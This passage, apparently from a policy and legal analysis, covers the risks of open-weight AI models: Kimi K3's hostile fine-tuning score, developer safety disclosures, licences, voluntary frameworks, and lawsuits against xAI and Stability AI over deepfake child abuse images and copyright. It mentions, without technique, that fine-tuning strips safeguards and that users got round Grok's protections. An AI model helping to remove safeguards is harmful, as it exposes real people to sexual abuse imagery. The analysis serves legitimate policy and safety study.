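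Moonshot's 81% also describes only the model as released. Judging how long the precaution will last would require knowing how much fine-tuning brings the score back to 90.5%. Maier notes that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights came out. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the model led the open-weight field on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so many people now have a reason to modify it.

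Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Kimi K3 separately and found it well behind the leading American models. But it warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Moonshot deserves credit for measuring that ability in its new model and publishing an unflattering number. However, a developer that releases a model after measuring 81% can hardly claim later that it did not know what the model could do.

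### What other developers report

Two surveys suggest that even this is unusual. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, one per organisation. Kamachee and colleagues did the same for ten popular video generators and also wrote to their developers.

| Precaution reported | Language models (of 10) | Video generators (of 10) |
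|---|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing under hostile fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |

gpt-oss is the only language model in the third row. One of the two video developers that reported filtering mentioned it only in an email and gave no details. The developers of the video generator Cosmos described trying to make it produce sexual content and CSAM, but they tested it as released, without fine-tuning it.

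Developers may have done more than they reported, and Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English. Developers also have a reason to stay silent, because publishing a worrying result gives critics, and perhaps a victim's lawyer, something to quote. Kamachee and colleagues expect this silence to continue unless regulation or public pressure changes the incentive. For now, the customary standard of care among open-weight developers is so low that meeting it is little evidence that a developer was careful.

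### What a licence asks of a modifier

Developers more often rely on licences. People who download the weights must accept the licence terms, and some licences, such as Stable Diffusion's original OpenRAIL licence, require them to pass those terms on with any derivative. Meta's licences for its Llama language models also require anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, which refers to a separate acceptable use policy. If a modifier breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the modifier must then delete the model.

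In theory, these terms, like Stability AI's ban on intimate deepfakes, apply to a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's fine-tune. But the original restrictions often go missing when people upload derivatives to a hub, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a licence is only a contract, and someone who receives the file from a stranger may never have agreed to it.

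Even when the terms clearly apply, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the modifier and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. The woman in the picture usually can't enforce the licence herself because she is not a party to it. Large, wealthy developers also struggle to enforce their licences. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

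Kamachee and colleagues found that five of the ten video generators had licences that mentioned intimate deepfakes. Reddit search results give no sign that prohibiting them deters anyone. The licence for Stable Video Diffusion has two sections against them, yet the model accounted for 46% of the results in sexual forums, compared with 24% in general ones. Mochi 1, whose licence doesn't mention the subject, accounted for 0.2% and 4%. However, the counts cover sexual content of all kinds, and the models differ in many other ways.

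A licence is more useful against a business with a known address, such as a company that sells an undressing app, and it can give a hub a clear reason to delete a derivative. Developers may hope that the licence shifts blame to whoever broke its terms. That could backfire, because a developer that expressly forbids intimate deepfakes has shown that it foresaw them, and a court might ask why it did nothing more effective to prevent them.

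### Promises and frameworks

The most directly relevant voluntary commitment concerns child safety. In April 2024 the charity Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, announced "Safety by Design" principles for generative AI. The first ten signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from their training data and to assess whether their models could generate it. They also promised to limit the hosting of other people's models that generate CSAM, which applies most directly to derivatives.

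Civitai's signature therefore mattered more than most, and Hugging Face was not among the first ten signatories. But the commitment left Civitai much room for interpretation. Four months after signing, for instance, it still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5. The principles also do not cover intimate deepfakes of adults, so Civitai could keep its likeness adapters online without breaking its promise.

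*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chang and Chmielinski for Partnership on AI (July 2024), takes a broader approach. It offers guidance rather than a pledge for companies to sign. It divides the work among original developers, modifiers, hosting services and application makers, and asks each group to set up its own controls. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on anonymous modifiers choosing to take part.

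The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) is the most demanding of the three towards the original developer. It was written by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself. It calls for developers to test a model under hostile fine-tuning before release, with full access to the weights, and to judge it by the most harmful version a well-resourced modifier could produce. Under the framework, a developer should release the weights without restriction only if the risk from likely derivatives, including versions without safeguards, is broadly acceptable. If the risk is higher but tolerable, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users.

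Z.AI gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example. In August 2026 it let selected security partners examine the model first, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework suggests monitoring derivatives on public hubs after a release and sharing warnings with other developers.

But the framework is meant for general-purpose models near the limit of current ability, and its red lines concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and mass manipulation. It recommends lighter measures for models well behind the leaders. People make intimate deepfakes, the most common harm, with fairly small, cheap image models, some of them several years old. A developer of such a model could follow the framework's main provisions and still do very little about these deepfakes.

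None of these documents gives victims any rights. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They note that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit the company to publishing one.

### The case against restricting open weights

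*The Open-Weight Paradox* rejects the assumption that restricting access makes people safer. It argues that withholding the weights leaves the real weakness in place, because fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from closed models. It predicts that restriction will move activity to unofficial copies and foreign services, where nobody can supervise it. As evidence, it cites an American investigation into a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted AI chips in about seven months. It also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

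Poorer countries would lose a lot without open-weight models. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest clusters. A government or university without such chips can't train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one, adapt it to local languages and keep sensitive data on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems* notes that DeepSeek's release of R1 also allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available.

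These are good arguments against banning capable open-weight models. They are much weaker against the precautions OpenAI and Moonshot took, because both companies still published the weights. OpenAI's test attacks on gpt-oss before its release do not harm a health ministry that later adapts the model. The evidence about displacement also comes from people unlike many of those who make intimate deepfakes. Chip smugglers have money and expertise, and an employee who ignores an office ban needs only a web browser. Neither case shows what a teenager would do if the easiest tools worked badly.

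The paper proposes building controls into hardware, such as chips that record training runs and limit computing that nobody has verified. It acknowledges difficulties with older chips and civil liberties. Those difficulties look decisive for likeness adapters, since a modifier can train one in minutes on a home graphics card. To catch that, authorities would have to monitor ordinary personal computers, which is far more intrusive than asking a few dozen developers to test their models.

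The objection about cost is stronger for small developers. Few universities could afford to simulate an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that staged release is harder for academics and small firms than for large firms. A duty modelled on OpenAI's tests could leave open-weight development to the richest companies. However, the GIFT experiments showed that image models can be tested for less.

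## Doe v. xAI and Stability AI: the claim that the original developer is liable for apps built on its model

In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user told a Tennessee teenager that someone she knew had turned ordinary photographs of her into sexual images. According to her lawyers, he had done the same to at least 18 other girls and traded the results online. Police arrested him later that month. She and two of the other girls sued Elon Musk's company xAI in a federal court in San José, California, on 16 March 2026, and added Stability AI in July. They want the original developer of an open-weight image model to pay for harm someone caused with an app built on it.

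### Two accounts of one app

The plaintiffs' first filing, Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), named only xAI as a defendant. Police had told one girl's mother that the perpetrator used xAI's model, Grok, through another company's phone app. The complaint also alleged that the app maker had bought access to Grok and that every image came from xAI's own servers. It made these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that the lawyers suspected them but could not yet prove them.

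The amended complaint of 14 July added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, whose abusers allegedly used Grok. The claims against Stability AI rest only on the Tennessee images. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the new allegation that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools".

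Both accounts could be true, because an app can send some requests to Grok and others to a model derived from Stable Diffusion. Federal procedure also lets plaintiffs plead alternative versions of events before they have seen the evidence. But they will eventually have to show which model made which image, probably from the app maker's records. If it was a Stable Diffusion model, they will also have to show which version, because Runway, not Stability AI, published version 1.5.

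The plaintiffs propose a nationwide class and a Tennessee subclass against each company. According to Lieff Cabraser, the classes cover everyone whose real childhood images someone used to make sexual content, through Grok for the xAI class and through apps built on Stability AI's models for the Stability AI class. xAI's logs might identify many members of the first class. Members of the second would have to trace their images to an app and then to its base model, which could make it hard to persuade a judge to try their claims together.

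They want damages, punitive damages and a court order for better safeguards. *Woman Claims Stepdad Used AI To Turn Photos Of Her* (2026) reports a demand for at least $150,000 per victim for each violation. A thousand victims with one violation each would bring the total to at least $150 million.

Stability AI called any suggestion that safety was not a top priority "categorically wrong". It later said that its acceptable use policy prohibits CSAM and that it had put "robust safeguards" in place since taking over Stable Diffusion's development in late 2022. That period includes the releases of version 2 and SDXL but not the August 2022 release, which Stability AI itself announced. Stability AI did not say in either statement, as reported, whether the perpetrator's app used one of its models.

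The claims against Stability AI appear to have produced no ruling or settlement by early December 2026. In September, the same court ruled in a separate class action that four other people brought over Grok. xAI had asked the judge to pause that case during related criminal proceedings and move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests.

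### Negligence and other people's crimes

To win in negligence, the plaintiffs must prove that Stability AI owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused them harm. Nobody is likely to dispute the harm. The claim is difficult because an app maker, a criminal, and perhaps someone who modified the model all acted between Stability AI's release of the model and the harm to the girls.

American courts rarely require anyone to protect strangers from criminals. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that such a duty normally depends on a special relationship, and Stability AI had none with three schoolgirls in Tennessee. But that rule covers people who fail to help, while anyone who creates a danger owes ordinary care. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the same court held a radio station liable for a motorist's death because its contest had sent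 teenage listeners racing across Los Angeles. The plaintiffs would argue that Stability AI created the danger by releasing a model that could draw both children and pornography.

A third party's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation either. Under a widely followed rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a defendant remains liable if its conduct was negligent because that very crime was likely. The plaintiffs have good evidence of that likelihood. Stability AI's chief executive warned users in November 2022 about models that combine children and pornography. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the amended complaint alleges that the company knew its models "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" without built-in safeguards.

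Causation looks like the weakest part of the negligence claim. Even if the harm was foreseeable, that does not prove that a precaution would have made a difference. Stability AI can argue that without its model the app maker would have used another, and the plaintiffs named a possible alternative in their first complaint.

On breach, the March complaint lists eleven measures that it calls industry standards. Most of them, such as screening prompts, checking finished images and reporting users, work only when the company runs the model itself. Stability AI could have filtered its training data and tested its models before release, so those are the omissions that matter. Few open-weight developers report doing even that much, so the company may say that it followed industry custom. American judges have distrusted that defence since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), because an entire industry can be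 careless. In that case, a tugboat owner lost although most of its competitors also did without weather radios.

Stability AI could also ask a jury to put most of the blame on the perpetrator, but Tennessee law limits that defense. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), the state's supreme court held that a negligent defendant cannot reduce its share of the blame by pointing to a deliberate wrong it had a duty to prevent. If Tennessee law applies and the jury finds such a duty, the perpetrator's guilt would not reduce the damages Stability AI owes.

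### Whether free weights are a defective product

Under strict product liability, the plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, but they would have to show that Stability AI supplied a product with a defective design and that the defect injured them. They would not need to have used the product themselves, because California has allowed injured bystanders to sue since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969).

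Stability AI will probably argue that model weights are a file of numbers, and therefore information rather than a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms. But the court distinguished the ideas in a book from tools such as aeronautical charts, and suggested that defective software might be treated like those tools. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Model weights are more like the chart than the mushroom guide because they perform a function when a computer runs them. However, *Garcia* concerned a finished app that the company ran on its own service.

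Tennessee law would be less favorable to the plaintiffs. Its product liability statute defines a product as a tangible object or goods, which a download arguably isn't. The plaintiffs' first complaint relied on California law, and the choice between the two states' laws could decide this claim.

It should matter less that Stability AI charged nothing for the download. Product liability applies to businesses that distribute goods commercially without selling them, so a company can be liable for a dangerous free sample. Stability AI used its open models to attract paying customers and sold licences and access to its own service. A university group that published similar weights for research would have a much better argument against product liability.

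Component suppliers have limited duties because they cannot control every machine that someone builds with their parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos in other companies' parts. But the rule doesn't protect a supplier whose component is itself defective. If the app used Stability AI's model as released, and that model could already sexualise a photograph of a child, the component itself was dangerous. If a modifier had first trained the model on pornography, Stability AI can argue that the app maker chose a dangerous part from someone else.

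Even then, the plaintiffs can reply that the modification was foreseeable. California's supreme court held in *Campbell v. Southern Pacific* (1978) that altering a product excuses its maker only if the alteration was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. Tennessee's statute also refers to unforeseeable alteration. A company that publishes weights so that people can adapt them will struggle to argue that adaptation was unforeseeable. Stability AI's chief executive told users in 2022 that anyone who wanted sexual content could add it by fine-tuning.

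I expect the component defence to help Stability AI more than the modification argument would, but only if evidence from the app shows that someone else supplied the dangerous ability.

### Stable Diffusion 2 as the safer design

California's main test for a complex design weighs its benefits against its risks. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiffs show that the design caused their injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states put the burden on the plaintiffs, who must identify a reasonable alternative design. Under either rule, the jury will want to know what a safer model would have looked like, and the plaintiffs can offer Stable Diffusion 2.0 as an example.

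The plaintiffs' lawyers accuse Stability AI of greed. They say the company filtered out sexual pictures, users complained, and it then, as their colleague Annika Martin put it, "rolled those guardrails right back" to regain popularity. The record supports this account for version 2.1 but is less clear for SDXL, because Stability AI has not published how strictly it filtered that model's training data.

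Version 2.0 is good evidence that filtering was feasible. Stability AI built it three months after the first release, using scores that already came with the dataset, so it could have applied the same filter in August 2022. The usual rule against using later safety improvements to prove an earlier defect shouldn't keep this evidence out. That rule covers only improvements made after the injury, and version 2.0 came out in 2022, while the Tennessee images date from 2025.

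Version 2.0 is less convincing as a complete alternative product. It generated poor images of people, and under *Barker* juries consider a safer design's disadvantages for consumers. Some users also disliked it because they wanted pornography. A court might give little weight to that complaint, though pornography depicting consenting or imaginary adults is mostly lawful. The plaintiffs would do better to propose a hypothetical model, SDXL with version 2.0's strict filter, and have an expert train a small version to measure the filter's effect on image quality.

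The plaintiffs would still have to show that the filter would have protected these three girls. The filter may have discouraged sexual fine-tuning, but modifiers still put 186 sexual derivatives of version 2 on Civitai, and an app maker needs only one. The app maker could also have kept using version 1.5. If the app ran on 1.5, the plaintiffs must argue that Stability AI should have filtered the first generation before anyone had a copy. That argument avoids the problem of older models in circulation, but the plaintiffs would again face the problem that Runway published version 1.5.

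### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe streets. To sue over one, a private plaintiff must have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. The claim appeals to the plaintiffs because a court can order a defendant to abate the nuisance as well as pay for it. In the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, Martin said the harm goes beyond the clients and is "a scourge on society".

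In *Ileto v. Glock* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states let shooting victims pursue negligence and nuisance claims against a gun maker over the way it distributed its weapons. Congress then gave gun makers broad immunity, and the victims lost. No such statute protects AI developers. But *Ileto* rested on allegations about how the company supplied a market it knew to be criminal, whereas a model released for public download is available to everyone.

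The public nuisance claim may fail because each girl's right not to appear in a sexual image is an individual right, and violating it thousands of times doesn't necessarily violate a public one. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that Stability AI promoted the harmful use. When a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), it relied on proof that the companies had promoted the paint for home interiors while knowing the danger. xAI advertised a "spicy" mode, but Stability AI is accused of giving in to users who disliked a filter, which isn't advertising.

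An abatement order cannot recall weights from private computers, but a judge could require stricter filtering of future models or make Stability AI report abusive derivatives to model hubs.

### The federal claims

Masha's Law lets people who were victims of certain child exploitation crimes as minors sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. It plainly covers altered photographs. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award to two girls against a lawyer who had himself edited innocent pictures of them into sexual ones for use as a courtroom exhibit. He was liable even though he hadn't touched either girl or meant to circulate the images.

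The March complaint accused xAI of knowingly producing, possessing and distributing the images, and based all three accusations on the claim that they passed through xAI's servers. That reasoning doesn't apply to Stability AI, whose model file was running on somebody else's machine. Stability AI did not produce, possess or distribute the images, at least in the ordinary sense. The plaintiffs could argue that the model "produces" the picture, whoever owns the computer, but the statute also requires knowledge, and Stability AI had no means of knowing that these images existed.

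Courts have been strict about proof of knowledge even in cases against companies that store users' files. MLex's *Apple wins dismissal of US claims that it knowingly abetted CSAM* (2025) reports that a federal judge threw out most of a class action over Apple's devices and cloud services because the plaintiffs had not shown that Apple "knowingly received or distributed" the material.

Arguing that Stability AI was an accomplice would not help the case against it much. The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank v. First Interstate* (1994) that a law allowing suits against wrongdoers doesn't automatically allow suits against their helpers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) and *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it said that a company that supplies the general public does not normally aid and abet crimes just because it knows some customers will commit them.

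The abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data don't make the claim viable. If Stability AI had knowingly possessed those images, the children in them might be able to sue under Masha's Law, but no one has alleged that the Tennessee plaintiffs are among those children.

The trafficking claim sets a lower standard of knowledge but requires the plaintiffs to prove more. The Trafficking Victims Protection Act allows suits against anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. The plaintiffs must prove an act of trafficking, a venture, participation and a benefit. Sex trafficking means causing a person to engage in a commercial sex act, and the girls engaged in none. Their lawyers may argue that the perpetrator received something of value by trading the images for other abuse material. That would strain the statute's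 wording, because the sex act itself is synthetic.

Participation would be hard to prove as well. In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), another federal appeals court let a trafficking claim against a software company proceed, but Salesforce had allegedly given tailored support to a website notorious for selling sex with minors. Stability AI may never have heard of the app in this case. This theory is the least likely to succeed of all those against Stability AI.

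### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It defeated most of the claims in the Apple case. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the original suit against xAI to test how far the protection extends to generated images.

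Section 230 fits Stability AI badly. It protects an "interactive computer service", roughly one that gives many users access to a server, but the Tennessee claims are about a downloadable file. A hub that hosts the file is much closer to what Congress meant to protect. The protection also ends where a company is responsible, even in part, for creating the content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the appeals court for the western states held that a website loses the protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. In the Tennessee case, software added the nudity to a clothed photograph that the perpetrator supplied.

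The plaintiffs have a second answer in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court let parents sue over an app feature that displayed a driver's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. Section 230 didn't apply because the parents were complaining about the company's own design, not about anyone's message. A claim that Stability AI should have filtered its training data is likewise about the company's own design. For the trafficking count, Congress has also made an exception to Section 230, but *Does v. Reddit* (2022) limits it to services whose own conduct breaks the criminal trafficking law.

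### Free speech

The plaintiffs' lawyers cite *New York v. Ferber* (1982) and later cases holding that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, along with several appeals court rulings that extend this to altered pictures of real children. Those cases settle whether the First Amendment protects the images, but not whether it protects the model, which also makes a great deal of lawful material.

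Stability AI could make a serious argument based on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The plaintiffs allege in the March complaint that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be kept from making CSAM. If so, the duty they want would require developers to remove a whole category of mostly lawful expression, and damages can burden speech as much as a statute can. The company might add that the court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) recognised computer source code as protected speech, although people cannot read a model's billions of weights as they can source code.

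The plaintiffs would probably reply that they object to what the model does, not to any idea it expresses. Courts apply a more forgiving standard to rules about function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. A duty to test a model before release would probably meet that standard easily, but it is less clear that a duty to strip out all nudity would.

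A dispute over Minnesota's ban on apps and websites that make fake nudes may give an early indication. xAI sued to block the law in July 2026, arguing, among other things, that its definition of "intimate part" covers body parts that people routinely show in public (Fortune, 2026). The Minnesota Attorney General replied that a company challenging an entire statute must show that the statute's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones.

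MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused on 4 September to suspend the Minnesota law, without deciding the First Amendment question. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court has sided with xAI and put the law on hold. Neither ruling decides whether a developer can owe damages to an identifiable child.

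### Servers and control

Nearly all of these claims are easier to make against xAI. One of the new plaintiffs alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her, taken when she was about 11. According to the complaint, xAI sent one report to the national hotline, left out the generated images and his internet address, and ignored investigators' requests for the address. Stability AI could not have made those mistakes, because it would never have received the photograph.

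xAI's owner, SpaceX, also faces suits that Oregon and Virginia announced on 23 November 2026. It blamed people who broke its terms and worked to get round its safeguards, as Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports. It added that it had "acted promptly to tighten its protections". That may help its reputation, but it also concedes that the company could change what the model did for every user, which is the power a negligence claim depends on.

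Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, would make this distinction the general rule. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that open weights divide control among several parties, and that each should answer for its own choices: developers for training, testing and release; hubs for the origin and integrity of files; product builders for how they deploy a model; and users for deliberate misuse. By analogy, Drupal's makers are not to blame for a fraudulent website that runs on Drupal, but they must handle security flaws responsibly.

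Applied to the Tennessee case, Buytaert's idea of control would make the perpetrator and the app maker answer for the images. It would not clear Stability AI, which chose the training data and when to release the model. Some defenders of open weights use a cruder version and ask only who could have stopped the harm on the day it happened. Unlike Buytaert's, that version has the perverse result that a company could escape responsibility by giving up control, and would be safer the less it knew about its users.

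It leaves open how careful a developer must be with the choices it controls, which is what most of the argument over Stable Diffusion 2 is about. It also leaves open who pays when the party with the most control is in prison, bankrupt or unknown. Tort law answers the second question differently by state, so a victim may collect the full sum in one and a small fraction in another. The Drupal analogy also favors developers too much, because Drupal isn't the source of a fraud committed with it, whereas an image model trained on pornography contributes part of the abuse.

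### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress would settle some of these points. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Stability AI could then no longer argue that weights are not a product, and Tennessee's requirement of a tangible object would not apply to the federal claim.

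The bill deals with modifiers through its rules for deployers, the people and companies that put an AI system to use. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or deliberately misuses it can become liable as if it were the developer. In the Tennessee case, this rule would probably apply to an app maker that had added a pornographic fine-tune. It would be less useful against an anonymous hobbyist who published the fine-tune and disappeared.

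Making the modifier liable also doesn't necessarily clear the original developer of liability. A plaintiff could still claim that the base model's design was defective when the developer released it, and the two sides would argue about causation much as they do now.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and remains a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who did not seek re-election.

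## Andersen, Getty and the Ultraman adapter: copyright liability for supplying a model

Artists and a photo agency began suing Stability AI in early 2023, more than three years before the Tennessee plaintiffs did. Their claims concern copied pictures rather than sexual abuse, but they also raise the question of when a company that supplies a model is liable for what other people do with it. American copyright owners avoid one of the defences in the Tennessee case, because Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims.

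Suppose a fan collects thirty pictures of a famous cartoon cat, uses them to train an adapter for Stability AI's SDXL, and uploads the adapter to a model hub. Other people download it and make new pictures of the cat, and some sell those pictures on T-shirts. The studio that owns the copyright in the cat could sue the fan and the T-shirt sellers, but the hub and Stability AI are easier to find and have more money.

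### Copying and helping others to copy

Copyright law reserves certain acts to the owner of a work, such as copying it, distributing copies and putting it online. Anyone who does one of these without permission commits direct infringement unless an exception applies. The main American exception is fair use, which courts decide by weighing factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. The fan copied thirty pictures and the T-shirt sellers printed new ones, so the studio could accuse them all of direct infringement.

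Stability AI never handled those thirty pictures. It may have copied other pictures of the cat to train SDXL, which would be its own direct infringement. But to recover damages from Stability AI for the adapter, the studio would have to show that the company is liable for what the fan and the other users did.

American law offers several ways to argue that a developer is liable for supplying a model. One is vicarious liability, which applies if a defendant could control the infringement and profited directly from it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) applies this test to pictures of the heroines of *Frozen*. A company that runs an image generator can control its output, but it may have no direct financial interest in infringement unless infringement is a major part of the service's appeal. A developer that publishes its weights also gives up control over the output.

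Contributory liability used to cover anyone who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a model host that learns its model is producing pictures of Nintendo characters and does nothing.

The Supreme Court has limited this kind of liability to protect useful technology. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) traces the limits to two cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Court refused to hold the maker of the Betamax video recorder liable merely because people could use it to infringe, since the recorder was also "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005), it allowed a claim against a file-sharing company for actively encouraging infringement, which lawyers call inducement.

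### Andersen and the free download

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and nine other artists accuse Stability AI of inducing copyright infringement. Their proposed class action, in federal court in San Francisco, also names Runway, the image generator company Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt as defendants. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed everything except a claim that Stability AI had copied pictures for training, but he let the artists amend their complaint.

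The Andersen plaintiffs' new complaint alleged that Stability AI induced infringement by giving away Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL, and that Runway did so by giving away version 1.5.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 12 August 2024 to dismiss the artists' claim that Stability AI induced copyright infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had argued that it never promoted the model for copying and that the artists did not dispute its substantial lawful uses. The judge distinguished the model from a video recorder because it is allegedly built largely on copyrighted works and its operation allegedly "necessarily invokes copies or protected elements of those works". He reasoned that if this is true, people infringe simply by running the model, and Stability AI may have designed it to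 make infringement easier.

The artists had only modest evidence for this, but at that stage a judge must assume that plausible factual allegations are true. They cited research in which models sometimes reproduced training pictures. They also quoted Stability AI's chief executive, who had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Judge Orrick postponed deciding whether reproduction was a glitch, as Stability AI contends, or part of the design.

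The chief executive's boast cannot be literally true. Two gigabytes divided among the 485 million pictures from the first stage of training leaves about four bytes for each, enough for four letters of text. But a model can memorise some pictures that occur many times in its data, and a famous cartoon cat appears far more often than most artists' work.

The artists also argue that the weights contain their works in mathematical form, so that anyone who distributes the weights distributes the works. Judge Orrick wrote that the change of medium did not bar this claim for now. If the artists prove it, hubs that host the base model and modifiers who publish merged models could also be direct infringers. Someone who publishes only an adapter would not be liable under this claim, because the adapter contains none of the base model's weights.

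In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory copyright infringement much harder to prove. A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion because Cox Communications, an internet provider, kept serving subscribers it knew were pirates. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* reports that the justices unanimously sided with Cox. A supplier is now liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. To prove intent, the copyright owner must show that the supplier actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler (2026), in *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement*, conclude that sellers of legitimate products are now much less likely to be held liable for what their users do.

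*Cox* weakens the artists' inducement claim. Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses, so they would probably have to prove that infringement was encouraged, and boasting about what a file contains does not invite anyone to copy. The host in the Nintendo example would probably escape contributory liability too, because knowing about infringement and doing nothing is no longer enough. Midjourney has argued that *Cox* defeats a similar claim by film and television studios, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the claim in *Andersen* survives *Cox*, or whether the artists' allegations are true.

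*Cox* does not affect claims of direct infringement, and some of these are going well for copyright owners. In April 2026 Stability AI failed to get most of an American lawsuit by Getty Images dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty alleges that the company copied more than 12 million photographs. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from an AI company that had trained its system on protected works. That company was building a rival to the copyright owner's legal research service, so developers of image generators may persuade courts that their case is different. A developer that loses such a lawsuit is liable for its own copying, whether or not anyone makes a harmful derivative.

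### Getty and the meaning of "infringing copy"

Getty also sued Stability AI in London, but withdrew its claim over training because the developers had trained Stable Diffusion outside the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later insisted that the court's order record that Getty had fought its primary infringement claims "all the way to closing submissions" before abandoning them, so that nobody could suggest an English court had ruled on them.

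Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which in English law concerns trade in infringing copies, such as importing pirated DVDs. Getty had to show that Stability AI had imported or distributed an "article" that was an infringing copy of its photographs, and that the company knew or had reason to believe this (Popple and Acton, 2026). An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty relied on this rule, arguing that the model's weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

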